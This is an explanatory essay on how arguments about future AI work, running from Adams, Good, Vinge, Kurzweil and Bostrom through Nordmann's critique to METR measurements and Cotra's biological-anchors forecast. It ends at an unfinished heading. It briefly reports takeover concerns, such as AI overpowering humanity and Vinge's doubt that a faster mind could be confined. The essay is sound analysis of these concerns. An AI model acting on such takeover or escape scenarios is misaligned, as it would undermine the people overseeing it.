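# Speculative Reasoning About the Future of AI: How the Arguments Work and How Far They Have Been Tested

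## What is speculative reasoning about AI, and where does it come from?

Speculative reasoning about AI starts from AI systems that do not yet exist and draws conclusions about the future or about what people should do now. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes speculation in general as a process of "conceptualizing beyond the factual" that combines imagination with extrapolation from what people already know. Grba is a hostile critic of speculation about AI, but the definition fits both hopeful and fearful speculation.

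In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that technological progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and that it would soon produce an "unimaginably great" future. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of such predictions, discusses both. Although Altman was hopeful and the signatories were worried, they all assumed that AI would become far more capable than it was at the time.

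Less than two weeks after the extinction statement, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited it when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. His proposal was the last step in the usual form of the argument, in which someone describes a technology that might be possible, projects what would follow from it, and calls for action now. That action may be anything from worldwide regulation to building the technology as early as possible. Each step needs its own support, but writers often treat the first as settled once they have described the second, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional. People who reject the conclusion also make assumptions about the future.

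### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term describes an effect and leaves open what kind of machine would produce it. For forecasting purposes Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, concentrates on systems that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. (Holden Karnofsky was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has paid for much of this research.)

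*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable mental work. Definitions vary. Fisher and Severini require only that the system match or surpass people across a range of tasks, and Grba attributes the variation to the lack of an agreed account of intelligence. Whether a prediction of AGI by a given year comes true can therefore depend on the definition used. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so progress accelerates. Many authors call the explosion, or the break in history that would follow it, the *singularity*.

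Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, opened his 1993 paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* with two predictions. The first was that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. This is a *capability claim*, a claim about what an AI system will be able to do by some date. The second was that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This is a *consequence claim*, a claim about what AI will do to the economy, to society or to human survival. Good evidence for the first prediction is not in itself evidence for the second, though the two are easy to confuse.

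Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This makes his prediction a *forecast*, because it ties an event to a date. Some forecasts also give a probability. A *scenario* describes in detail one way events could unfold, and its author need not think it likely. Vinge's paper also includes a scenario, in which a program that has never responded to anything wakes up after researchers adjust a few of its parameters.

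Most forecasts about advanced AI come with *subjective probabilities*, numbers that state how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He could not base these figures on how often transformative AI had arrived before, because it never had. Subjective probabilities can still be judged by their *calibration*, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them will occur. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but transformative AI will arrive at most once.

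### Henry Adams and the coal curve

This form of reasoning is older than the computer. The American historian Henry Adams used a version of it in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, where he measured progress by coal output. He roughly estimated that the usable power from the world's coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines in 1900 got three or four times as much power from a ton as engines in 1840. He then applied the same rate to ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the Atlantic. Halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which Adams thought accurate enough, though he gave no measured figure for 1835 to compare it with.

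He then extended the rate to science, weapons and thought, and concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He called for action on education, writing that the human mind had always managed to react to new forces but that this time "it would need to jump".

In an essay he dated 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams replaced doubling with a law of squares. He divided history into phases, each with an average speed equal to the square of the one before. If the long religious phase has a speed of 36, the mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 has a speed of 1,296, and the twentieth century has a speed of 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million. Adams called that "equivalent to a straight line to infinity".

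The lengths of the phases shrink by the reverse rule, so each lasts the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, so the electric phase should last the square root of 300, which he took as about seventeen and a half, and end in 1917. The next phase would last about four years, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Fisher and Severini give 2025 as his date for the straight line. That year comes from a variant in which the mechanical phase lasts 400 years instead of 300, and the next two phases last 20 years and about four and a half.

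Adams offered all this as a guess, partly for amusement, and acknowledged that a long stationary period might follow instead. Still, his formula is flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. He measured the mechanical phase as 300 years, which gave an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years. If he had measured it as 3,600 months, the electric phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years. His coal figures were at least based on observation, but his dates came from a formula that he said he had chosen for convenience.

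### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Unlike Adams, who reasoned from a curve, the mathematician Alan Turing reasoned about a thinking machine. In 1951 he argued that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, he thought that humans as a species ought to feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

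In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism by which the worry could come true. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

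Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of the machine, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. He saw the explosion as a reason to hurry, whereas later authors wanted to prevent or steer it.

The argument holds up well as far as "could design better machines", but the next step is weaker. The definition doesn't rule out that a machine might make one small improvement to its own design and that the second would be much harder.

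### Vinge's mechanisms and Kurzweil's curves

Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable. He held then that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about, and that this was not important. His 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, was much more detailed, and Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in it: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition.

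The acceleration Vinge described came mainly from computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (single computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement of the brain) and noted that the first three depended largely on hardware. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and added a new argument about competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will.

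The argument depends heavily on this claim about people. If it is false, a government, or all governments together, could decide to stop, and the first two mechanisms would show only what might happen. Vinge gave little evidence for it beyond the size of the incentives.

He was more careful about hardware. He reported a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people had assumed, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. He also described what would count against his prediction, more plainly than most writers in this tradition have. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work, and nothing would ever "wake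 up".

Vinge thought the outcome could be as bad as human extinction, and he doubted that anyone could confine a mind much faster than their own. But he believed people could still influence the starting conditions, and he recommended research on ways to make people more capable, such as better interfaces and chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied less on a sudden runaway than on a long exponential trend in technology. He accepted the objection that no single technology keeps up exponential growth, since each grows slowly, then fast, then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But as Fisher and Severini summarise his reply, a new technology takes over as the old one flattens and builds on what came before, so each S-curve is steeper than the last and together they add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil called this pattern the law of accelerating returns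 and traced it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. In 2005 he placed the singularity, which he understood as a merging of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s. His reply explains how growth could continue past the limits of any one technology, but it doesn't show that a successor will always be ready in time.

### Bostrom's two conditions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the shorter of two versions of an essay he published under that title, finds both hope and danger in superintelligent machines. It argues that they would be the last invention people needed to make, and that their actions could also decide whether humanity has a future.

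The longer version, Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity*, addresses the gap in Good's argument. More intelligence should speed up research, other things being equal, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, and later ones may require more and more ability and labour. A feedback loop alone therefore does not show that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bostrom's first condition for an explosion is that intelligence must grow faster than the difficulty of each further improvement.

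Suppose, for example, that each improvement doubles the designers' ability. If the next improvement always takes four times as much work, each round takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows even though AI is improving AI. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, each round takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many rounds would take only four times as long as the first. In reality something would interrupt the series, which is why the second condition requires the rapid growth to last long enough to bring about a radical change in the human condition "before running out of steam".

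Fisher and Severini instead give Bostrom's two conditions as present technological trends continuing indefinitely and superintelligence being feasible. The pair in the longer essay is more useful for judging the prospect of an explosion, since superintelligence could be feasible and still arrive gradually. Bostrom suggested that this prospect might be easiest to assess by considering only gains in quantity, not quality. If software could reproduce a human mind, people could copy it in minutes or hours, and the supply of skilled labour would grow as fast as the hardware to run it.

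In a note to the same essay, he observed that the expected date of the singularity kept receding by roughly one year per year. He cited Good, who in 1965 expected it before 2000; Vinge, who in 1993 expected it before 2023 (Vinge's outer limit was actually 2030); and Kurzweil, who in 2005 expected it by 2045. Three authors are a very small sample, but the pattern gives some reason not to rely on the dates.

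Later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used surveys of experts to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the polls, and suspect that the polls recorded the older speculation as expert opinion. That seems plausible, though they infer it from who answered and do not test it.

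### What has come true so far

Some of what these writers imagined now exists. In 1993 Vinge wanted interfaces that would let people use computers and networks without sitting in one spot, and mobile phones do that. In 2021 Karnofsky pointed to AI models that competed with people at recognising speech and classifying images, well under a century after the first programmable electronic computer. Superintelligence across nearly all mental work is still a projection, and so are the runaway intelligence explosion, Altman's great future and the extinction that Hinton and others warned of. Good's deadline passed a quarter of a century ago, and Vinge's runs until 2030.

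## How does the argument get from what is possible to what will happen?

Vinge concludes that if the singularity can happen, it will. This shortens an argument that usually has six steps: the laws of physics allow a technology, people or machines can build it, someone will build it by a certain date, many people or organisations will then use it, its use will have a stated effect, and therefore people must act now. Each claim can be true while the next is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

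Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a much-discussed case in the 2000s. In its boldest version, *molecular manufacturing* (also called molecular nanotechnology), tiny machines would assemble goods atom by atom. Some advocates argued that if this became achievable within 20 to 50 years, societies had to prepare for global abundance and reorganise their economies.

| Step | The claim about molecular manufacturing | Evidence it needs |
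|---|---|---|
| Physics allows it | Placing atoms one by one breaks no law of nature | A calculation from known laws, or something in nature that already does it |
| Someone can build it | Engineers can make machines that place atoms reliably and in bulk | A detailed design, working parts, a prototype |
| It arrives by a date | The machines exist within 20 to 50 years | The remaining obstacles, the rate of progress on each, the money and labour available |
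| Many people use it | Factories adopt the machines | Costs, demand, regulation, the spread of comparable technologies |
| It has the stated effect | Goods become abundant everywhere | A causal account that includes how people and institutions respond, and data from early use |
| People must act now | Governments should redesign their economies | A comparison of acting now with waiting, and with other uses of the same effort |

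In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman said that, as far as he could see, the principles of physics did not rule out moving things atom by atom. Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum quote the talk in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, a collection edited by Schummer and Baird (2004). Feynman did not say when atoms might be moved this way, and his remark is not evidence about abundance.

The call for action differs from the other steps because it is a judgement about what to do. It doesn't require certainty about the technology, just as people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. Certainty wouldn't be enough to justify acting now either, because there may be nothing useful to do yet. The forecast, however, depends on all the earlier steps being right, so doubts about them add up.

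### Nordmann's critique

The most prominent criticism of such arguments is Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007), which discusses nanotechnology and proposals to enhance human beings, for example by extending life indefinitely or linking brains to machines.

His main charge is foreshortening the conditional, which means treating the "if" as settled once the "then" has been stated. His clearest example is about ageing. It is fair to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The foreshortened version drops that condition, so that anyone who questions whether research can deliver immortality is already complicit in murder.

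Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, analyses another of Nordmann's examples, the argument that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read minds, so the research threatens privacy. An ethicist who starts work on the privacy problem has assumed, without checking, that the connection will come and that it will let machines read thoughts. A working implant would establish only the first claim. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, explain why the second is doubtful. Sensors and imaging were improving fast, but mind-reading also needs progress in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology, which tend to move much more slowly.

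Nordmann found the same slide from what is possible to what will happen in writers who were not credulous. James Wilsdon, of the British think tank Demos, wrote of enhancement technologies moving from science fiction "into the laboratory, and eventually into the marketplace". The phrase implies that the technologies will be built, that they will arrive in time and that people will adopt them, without evidence for any of these claims. Extending a trend line can involve the same slide. The minutes of one workshop, for example, extrapolated from a few years' progress in brain-computer interfaces to interfaces that match the speed of natural speech.

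A remote technology also seems nearer if it looks like an extension of what people already have. Nordmann calls this conflation. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had described agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport as attempts "to transcend our nature". Nordmann answers that plumbing makes life easier within ordinary human limits but does not remove them. If he is right, plumbing's long success is no evidence that engineers can abolish ageing. He wrote that all known technology was like plumbing in this respect, but conceded in a note that readers would produce counter-examples and that perhaps he should speak only of technology he knew and understood.

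Caplan's comparison is also a straw man, because it portrays the sceptic as denying that technology has ever changed people. Nordmann saw a subtler version in a 2006 paper by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspected that much opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things are. They proposed a test in which a person who objects to both raising and lowering human intelligence seems to believe that its current level is exactly the best one, and ought to say why. Nordmann replied that people can refuse enhancement without believing this, for instance because they do not regard a human being as a set of separately adjustable quantities. He admitted that his objection did not straightforwardly apply to a second test in the same paper.

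Nordmann's larger objection is that Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof. They ask doubters to justify themselves, whereas people who want action on global warming must produce evidence of the threat. Nordmann found the same reversal in Bostrom's 2006 essay on AI. Bostrom wrote there that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI, he argued, was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility that intelligent machines would arrive within 50 years.

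Nordmann reads this as a leap from uncertainty to equal probability. He compares it to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. This criticism seems too harsh, since Bostrom gave no probabilities in the passage and only asked readers to consider a possibility. But Nordmann is right that "nobody has shown it to be impossible" is very weak support, because people can say that about almost anything.

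The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had already asked when such thin support is enough, in an essay in Schummer and Baird's collection. He called the pattern a *mere possibility argument*. Its conclusion is either that people should not develop a technology because it can lead to a bad outcome (the negative form), or that they should because it can lead to a good one (the positive form). Sometimes the argument is sound. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly finished pistol at their own head for fun and is about to pull the trigger, the possibility that it is loaded is reason enough to stop, even if nobody has any reason to think it is.

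There is no limit to the number of these arguments, because almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. To deal with this problem, Hansson suggests checking whether the same possibility applies equally to other technologies and usually disregarding it if it does. A possibility that passes this check must still be weighed against others. For example, tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

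Nordmann says that many promises about nanotechnology also rest on an unexamined belief that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature do not forbid. He separates *physical possibility*, which covers everything the laws of nature allow, from *technical possibility*, which covers only what people can build. The logician Alasdair Urquhart had made a related objection to philosophers' reliance on machines that exist only in the mathematical sense. For example, a machine could converse perfectly by looking up its answers in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible hour of conversation. The table exists in mathematics, but nobody could ever make one because it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms.

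### Why he blames both sides, and the contrast with global warming

Nordmann criticizes the opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters. He argues that anyone who argues at length against a future technology treats it as coming and takes on the burden of proof. He points to *Better Humans*, a 2006 collection of essays in which visionaries make the case for enhancement and critics then respond. Debating whether enhancement is desirable makes it look feasible. He thinks the editors' first practical suggestion should have been to find out what new capabilities people might actually face. Promoters can benefit from this effect. Nordmann and Rip observe that the most visionary champions of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, because the discussion made its power more credible.

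Hansson noticed that enthusiasts and critics each saw clearly how uncertain the other side's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of their own.

Nordmann uses global warming as an example of sound reasoning about the future. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" has the same grammar as the arguments he attacks. But people responded by asking whether there was reason to believe the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it, not by working out an ethics for life in a submerged country. Both questions are about present conditions and the past. The projection followed, in a physical model, from conditions that people had already created, and it assumed no new capability or scientific breakthrough.

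The contrast shows a limit of Nordmann's position, since it can be a mistake to treat a future as too hypothetical. Urueña gives the effects of climate change as a case where people may have done so. Nordmann's comparison is still useful for the order of work it suggests, which is to examine the "if" before putting much effort into the "then".

### The replies of Roache and Grunwald

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should put their effort where it protects or produces the most value, rather than worry about how speculative a topic is. She argued that preparing for a bad enough outcome can be worthwhile even if it is very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of a thousand lives. If ethicists debated only probable developments, they would rule out preparation for such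 disasters and leave scientists without ethical guidance while it could still influence their work.

De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, places Roache among those who defend thinking ahead, and agrees that a potentially vast impact may justify attention to an improbable scenario. But she points out that multiplying probability by impact requires a probability, and nobody knows it for a technology at an early stage. Nordmann and Rip object that preparation takes attention away from other issues. While ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which could greatly help patients with Parkinson's disease but also alter moods and even personalities.

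Roache's principle seems correct, and Nordmann has no good answer to it. A severe outcome lowers the probability at which preparation becomes worthwhile. But somebody still has to argue that the probability is above that level, and that argument needs every step in the same chain.

Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position in a 2010 paper and a later book chapter. He accepts speculation about future technologies if those who speculate clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, which tells people what to do in actual cases. People can learn from an imagined future what they believe about human nature, or which of their concepts would fail under strange conditions, without having a duty to prepare for it. On this view, someone may work through the whole chain of argument as an exercise but may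 not conclude that "people must act now". Nordmann had already allowed for something similar. He thought it fascinating to ask whether people free to choose their own bodies and minds would choose the ones they have, as long as nobody mistook the question for foresight.

Urueña builds on this to argue that Nordmann treats all thinking about the future as an attempt to predict it. *Exploratory* anticipation instead compares several plausible futures to improve decisions in the present, and it can succeed even if none of them comes about. But Urueña accepts Nordmann's warning that every "what if" exercise takes some assumptions as given, so the people who run it need to examine the "ifs" as well. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, makes a distinction similar to Grunwald's. He argues that unrealistic cases are easier to justify in foundational moral philosophy, if its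 principles are supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances, than in applied ethics, where such cases can divert attention from urgent problems.

### What survives now that some of the "ifs" have come true

Nordmann used Bostrom's remarks on AI as an example of asking readers to think about "something that remains incredible". Later evidence counts against that judgment. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reports measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, six hours in 2025 and twelve hours in 2026. AI systems already do a large part of the programming that AI research requires. Someone who had followed Nordmann's advice and waited for AI to present practical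 problems would have started late, which is the danger Roache had in mind.

Nordmann's objections to the reasoning hold up better than his judgement of the technology. Bostrom's 2006 passage gave no evidence that human-level AI would arrive by 2050. METR's measurements are evidence, and a person who cites them is making a different and much stronger argument. The burden of proof has therefore shifted on this one question, for a reason Nordmann could accept, but not on the later steps. AI's ability to complete twelve-hour tasks doesn't establish how it will affect wages, or whether any number of AI systems could design a machine that builds goods from atoms.

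The charge of conflation matters less for AI than it did for human enhancement. The charge depended on a contrast between tools that help people within their limits and technologies that would remove those limits, but AI could transform society without changing anyone's body or mind.

Advanced AI now deserves scrutiny by Nordmann's own standard. His test for a reasonable extrapolation was whether it underpins research that somebody is currently funding, and he wanted ethicists to question the visions behind such research. Companies now fund work whose declared aim is superintelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar questions one of these visions in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that a superintelligent system could be safe and do what its makers intend, yet still take control of public life away from voters. On his view, a company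 that pursues such a system without considering how it could remain under democratic control is therefore already putting democracy at risk.

Lazar also proposes a rule for how far ahead to look. His *technological horizon* covers the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know of present AI and institutions. He recommends asking what hazards and opportunities would follow within that horizon if AI gained a particular capability, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users would enter an economy in which a few platform companies already hold great power, and would tend to concentrate that power further. He presents this as a hazard that people could reduce, without predicting that they will fail to.

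He places transformative AI inside the horizon. He thinks it will probably resemble existing systems and come from the companies that now lead the field, in a world whose institutions are still recognisable. He grants that reasonable experts disagree. The case for his view is weaker the less the imagined AI resembles current systems, and he compares forecasting the results of unconstrained scientific progress to forecasting what would happen if a genie granted unlimited wishes.

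### From automated research to Dyson swarms

Molecular manufacturing has reappeared in arguments about AI, as something that AI would invent. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) examine the claim that the world will become unrecognisable a few years after AI takes over AI research. In the versions they discuss, it will have nanotechnology, spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, and Dyson swarms (vast collections of satellites that capture much of a star's energy). They quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two into the process. The essay appeared in July in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, but it expresses Denain and Ho's own views.

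The claim combines two arguments. The first is that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. The second is that enough of this AI could develop nanotechnology or a Dyson swarm within a couple of years.

People have studied the effects of automating AI research in some detail. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, for instance, examines how much researchers can speed up the work by doing more of it in parallel. Depending on how fast the scope for parallel work improves, automation could lead to an explosion, a slower explosion, or only faster exponential growth. This refines Bostrom's condition that intelligence must grow faster than the difficulty of improving it, and identifies which quantities researchers need to estimate. Denain and Ho consider rapid improvement quite plausible, or at least see no bottleneck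 clearly strong enough to prevent it.

They find almost no comparable work on how hard the resulting technologies are to build. The argument assumes that a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. That may be true of only some technologies, since a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe. If a technology needs 20 years of thinking followed by 30 years of experiments and construction, AI that does the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total from 50 years to a little over 30. If AI also makes the physical work ten times faster, the total falls to about three years and two months. Better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is physical and how much AI can speed it up, and knowing how intelligent the AI is does not answer either question.

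*The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a physical build-up in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them in fully autonomous factories, and finally nanotechnology does the building. The build-up would probably start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, although the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. The last stage still depends on someone showing that the nanotechnology can be built. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. Denain and Ho accept this as proof that physical things can multiply that fast, but consider it weak evidence about machines that AI might build.

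The remedy in the Epoch AI essay begins with choosing one technology and defining it concretely. Its example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The next step is to state assumptions about the AI. One could assume that each AI runs on a single advanced chip and can replace a remote worker, or specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The last step is to estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Varying the assumptions then shows which matter most.

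This is a form of *exploratory engineering*, in which people work out a detailed and plausible route to a technology that nobody can yet build. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did so for self-replicating probes. They combined a design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued from the physics that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. They did not consider how much sooner AI might make this possible. Denain and Ho know of only one public work that includes assumptions about AI's effect, Damon Binder's study of energy after AGI. Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks.

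Denain and Ho offer two successes of exploratory engineering in reply to people who dismiss it as a trick that never works. One is from 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached outer space, when the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation of rocket motion to argue that liquid fuels could get a rocket away from Earth and that gunpowder could not. In its simplest form, the equation says that a rocket's final speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. To reach eight kilometres a second, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit, a rocket with an exhaust speed of four kilometres a second must weigh about 7.4 times as much full as empty. With an exhaust speed of one kilometre a second, it must weigh about 3,000 times as much. The laws of physics allow the second rocket, but nobody could build it.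 The calculation therefore helps show what is technically possible, and it can count against a design as well as for one.

The other success is the writer Arthur C. Clarke's plan for three satellites at fixed points above the equator, which would relay radio, television and telephone signals to almost the whole world. The technology arrived about 19 years later.

Denain and Ho admit that they chose these cases to make their point, and that the record might look far worse if people could see all the failed attempts. The examples show that the method can work, but its success rate is unknown. Both examples also concern whether someone could build something, which they consider easier to predict than when it will exist. Adding assumptions about AI helps in estimating a date, but the estimate's accuracy depends on those assumptions.

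Denain and Ho respond to the objection that nobody can model a mind far beyond their own by modelling something weaker, a billion AIs that each match the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they couldn't, smarter ones still might. Showing that they couldn't would at least narrow the dispute to how much smarter the AIs would have to be.

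Neither result would show whether anyone will want a Dyson swarm or what effect it would have. Either result could still change what people should do now. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists dangers that people need to deal with to enjoy the benefits of such an explosion, including AI that overpowers humanity, a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and destructive technologies such as nanotechnology. If nanotechnology turned out to need 50 years of physical work even with a billion expert AIs, preparing for it would become less urgent, but the danger of a takeover by people who control the AI would remain.

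## What do trend lines and growth models assume?

Forecasters often extend a trend to predict when a technology will arrive. A small example comes from the workshop minutes that Nordmann criticised, on brain-computer interfaces that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen by concentrating. The interfaces carried 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress".

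On a common estimate, speech carries about 39 bits a second, or 2,340 bits a minute. If "a similar rate" means exponential growth, multiplying by 20 every four years, the interfaces reach that speed in 2011. If it means linear growth, adding 38 bits a minute every four years, they reach it in about 2248. Both projections fit the two data points exactly. The workshop's date of 2020 matches neither projection. It would require the speed to double about every two years and five months, whereas between 2002 and 2006 it doubled about every eleven months.

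The target also affects the projected date, by an amount that depends on the curve. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, or eight bits a letter. At that rate, conversation at 150 words a minute comes to about 7,200 bits a minute, three times the first figure. Using this higher target delays the exponential date by about a year and a half and the straight-line date by about five centuries.

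In 2023 two research teams in California published results from implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about 40 and 50 percent of conversational speed. Roughly a quarter of the words were wrong. Those speeds equal 1,000 to 1,200 bits a minute, the unit used in the first calculation. For the same year, the straight line gives about 200 bits a minute and the exponential curve gives more than 13 million. The workshop's forecast was too optimistic, but its date was much more accurate than the date from either curve.

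Nordmann also doubted that there was any trend to extend. He argued that thoughts have content and that nobody knew whether scientists could locate that content in the brain, so progress in steering a device by concentration was not progress towards communicating thoughts. The 2023 implants leave that question open, because they decode the signals for moving the lips, tongue and jaw rather than the content of thoughts. But they show that engineers could get a good part of the way to the speed of speech without locating that content.

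### Biological anchors

Forecasts of AI usually use more data and include some account of what drives the trend. A landmark example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI from *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system.

Her method is known as biological anchors because she used biological quantities to estimate how much compute would be enough. According to *Biological Anchors* by Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, she first estimated how much calculation a human brain does, and then how much compute it would take to train an artificial neural network that does as much. She also used stranger anchors, such as all the calculation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.

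Her other inputs were how fast computing gets cheaper, how much more companies spend on it each year, and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result (*algorithmic progress*). Multiplying the yearly growth in all three gives the growth in *effective compute*, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently people use it. In the model, transformative AI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. Cotra's median was around 2050, meaning even odds that it arrives by then.

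Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews Cotra's growth rates, drawing on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared them with data from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithmic progress would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the later figure was about 200 percent. Training runs also grew longer, which she had not modelled. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had projected.

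Alexander estimates that the model had to cover about twelve orders of magnitude. In a simplified calculation, that takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting algorithmic progress alone reduces the 22 years to about 13. But a tenfold error in the compute requirement changes the answer by less than two years, even at the slower rate, so the anchors, which many critics attacked, had little influence on the date.

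Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper about six image-recognition systems, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could make progress on transformative AI only through substitutes. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where most of the gains have already been made, and hard ones.

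Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for important growth rates where it should have used ranges. This helps explain why it assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Tom Davidson published a version of the model in 2023 that also lets AI speed up AI research. With Epoch AI's data, its forecast moves from the early 2040s to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging because 2030 matches current expectations. But agreement with other forecasts is weak support, since they could all be wrong together. Data since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of how much compute transformative AI requires, which can't be tested until someone builds it.

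### Time horizons as an input

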